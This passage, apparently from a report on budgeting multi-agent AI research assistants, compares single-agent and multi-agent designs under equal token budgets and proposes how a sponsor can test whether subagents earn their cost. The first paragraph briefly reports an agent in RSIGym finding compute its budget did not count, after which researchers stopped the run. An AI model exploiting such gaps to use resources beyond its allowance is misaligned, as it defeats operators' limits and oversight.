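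A limit also works only if the software enforces it and counts everything. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes software that sets spending limits before a run begins. It reports a defect in the enforcement that an operator could not have noticed, because everything visible was correct. The developers found the defect by asking which test would fail if they deleted the enforcement code. In one run of *RSIGym* (2026), a research agent with a fixed budget found computing power that the budget didn't count, and the researchers stopped the run.

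### Checking whether extra subagents earn their cost

A sponsor can learn more by giving different designs the same budget and comparing their results. The first section mentioned one such comparison, from April 2026. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, using four models and two sets of questions that require chaining facts together. The table shows average accuracy for three of the six budgets they tried:

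| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Agents working in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Agents with separate subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Agents with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no design had room for useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent had the highest average. By 10,000, three of the multi-agent designs had nearly caught up.

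Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason for the single agent's advantage. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents write from $C$ and pass on. A message can leave out information about the answer but can't add any that wasn't in $C$, so

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the search subagent summarizes ten studies and leaves out a footnote that overturns one of them, the agent that writes the answer can't recover it from the summary.

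This argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, which real models don't. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, agents working in sequence did better than one agent. Debate was also often the best design for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions. The study didn't include tools, so its results don't show whether a research assistant that searches the web needs subagents.

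A sponsor could run a similar test on its own work. The user of the research assistant might take 200 past questions with known answers and give both a single agent and the full team one million tokens per question. The count should include prompts and messages, which Tran and Kiela left out of their budgets. If the single agent answers 140 correctly and the team 141, the result is not good evidence that the team's extra subagents are worth the tokens they use. If the team answers 165, they probably are. Removing one subagent at a time and giving its tokens to the others would then show which subagents contribute.

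Repeating the test with smaller budgets would show how much of the million tokens is discretionary. In Tran and Kiela's results, raising the single agent's budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increased its accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. A sponsor that saw such a small gain could cut the budget sharply without asking any agent how much it needed. The sponsor should also measure time, since subagents that work in parallel may finish sooner even when they don't answer more questions correctly.
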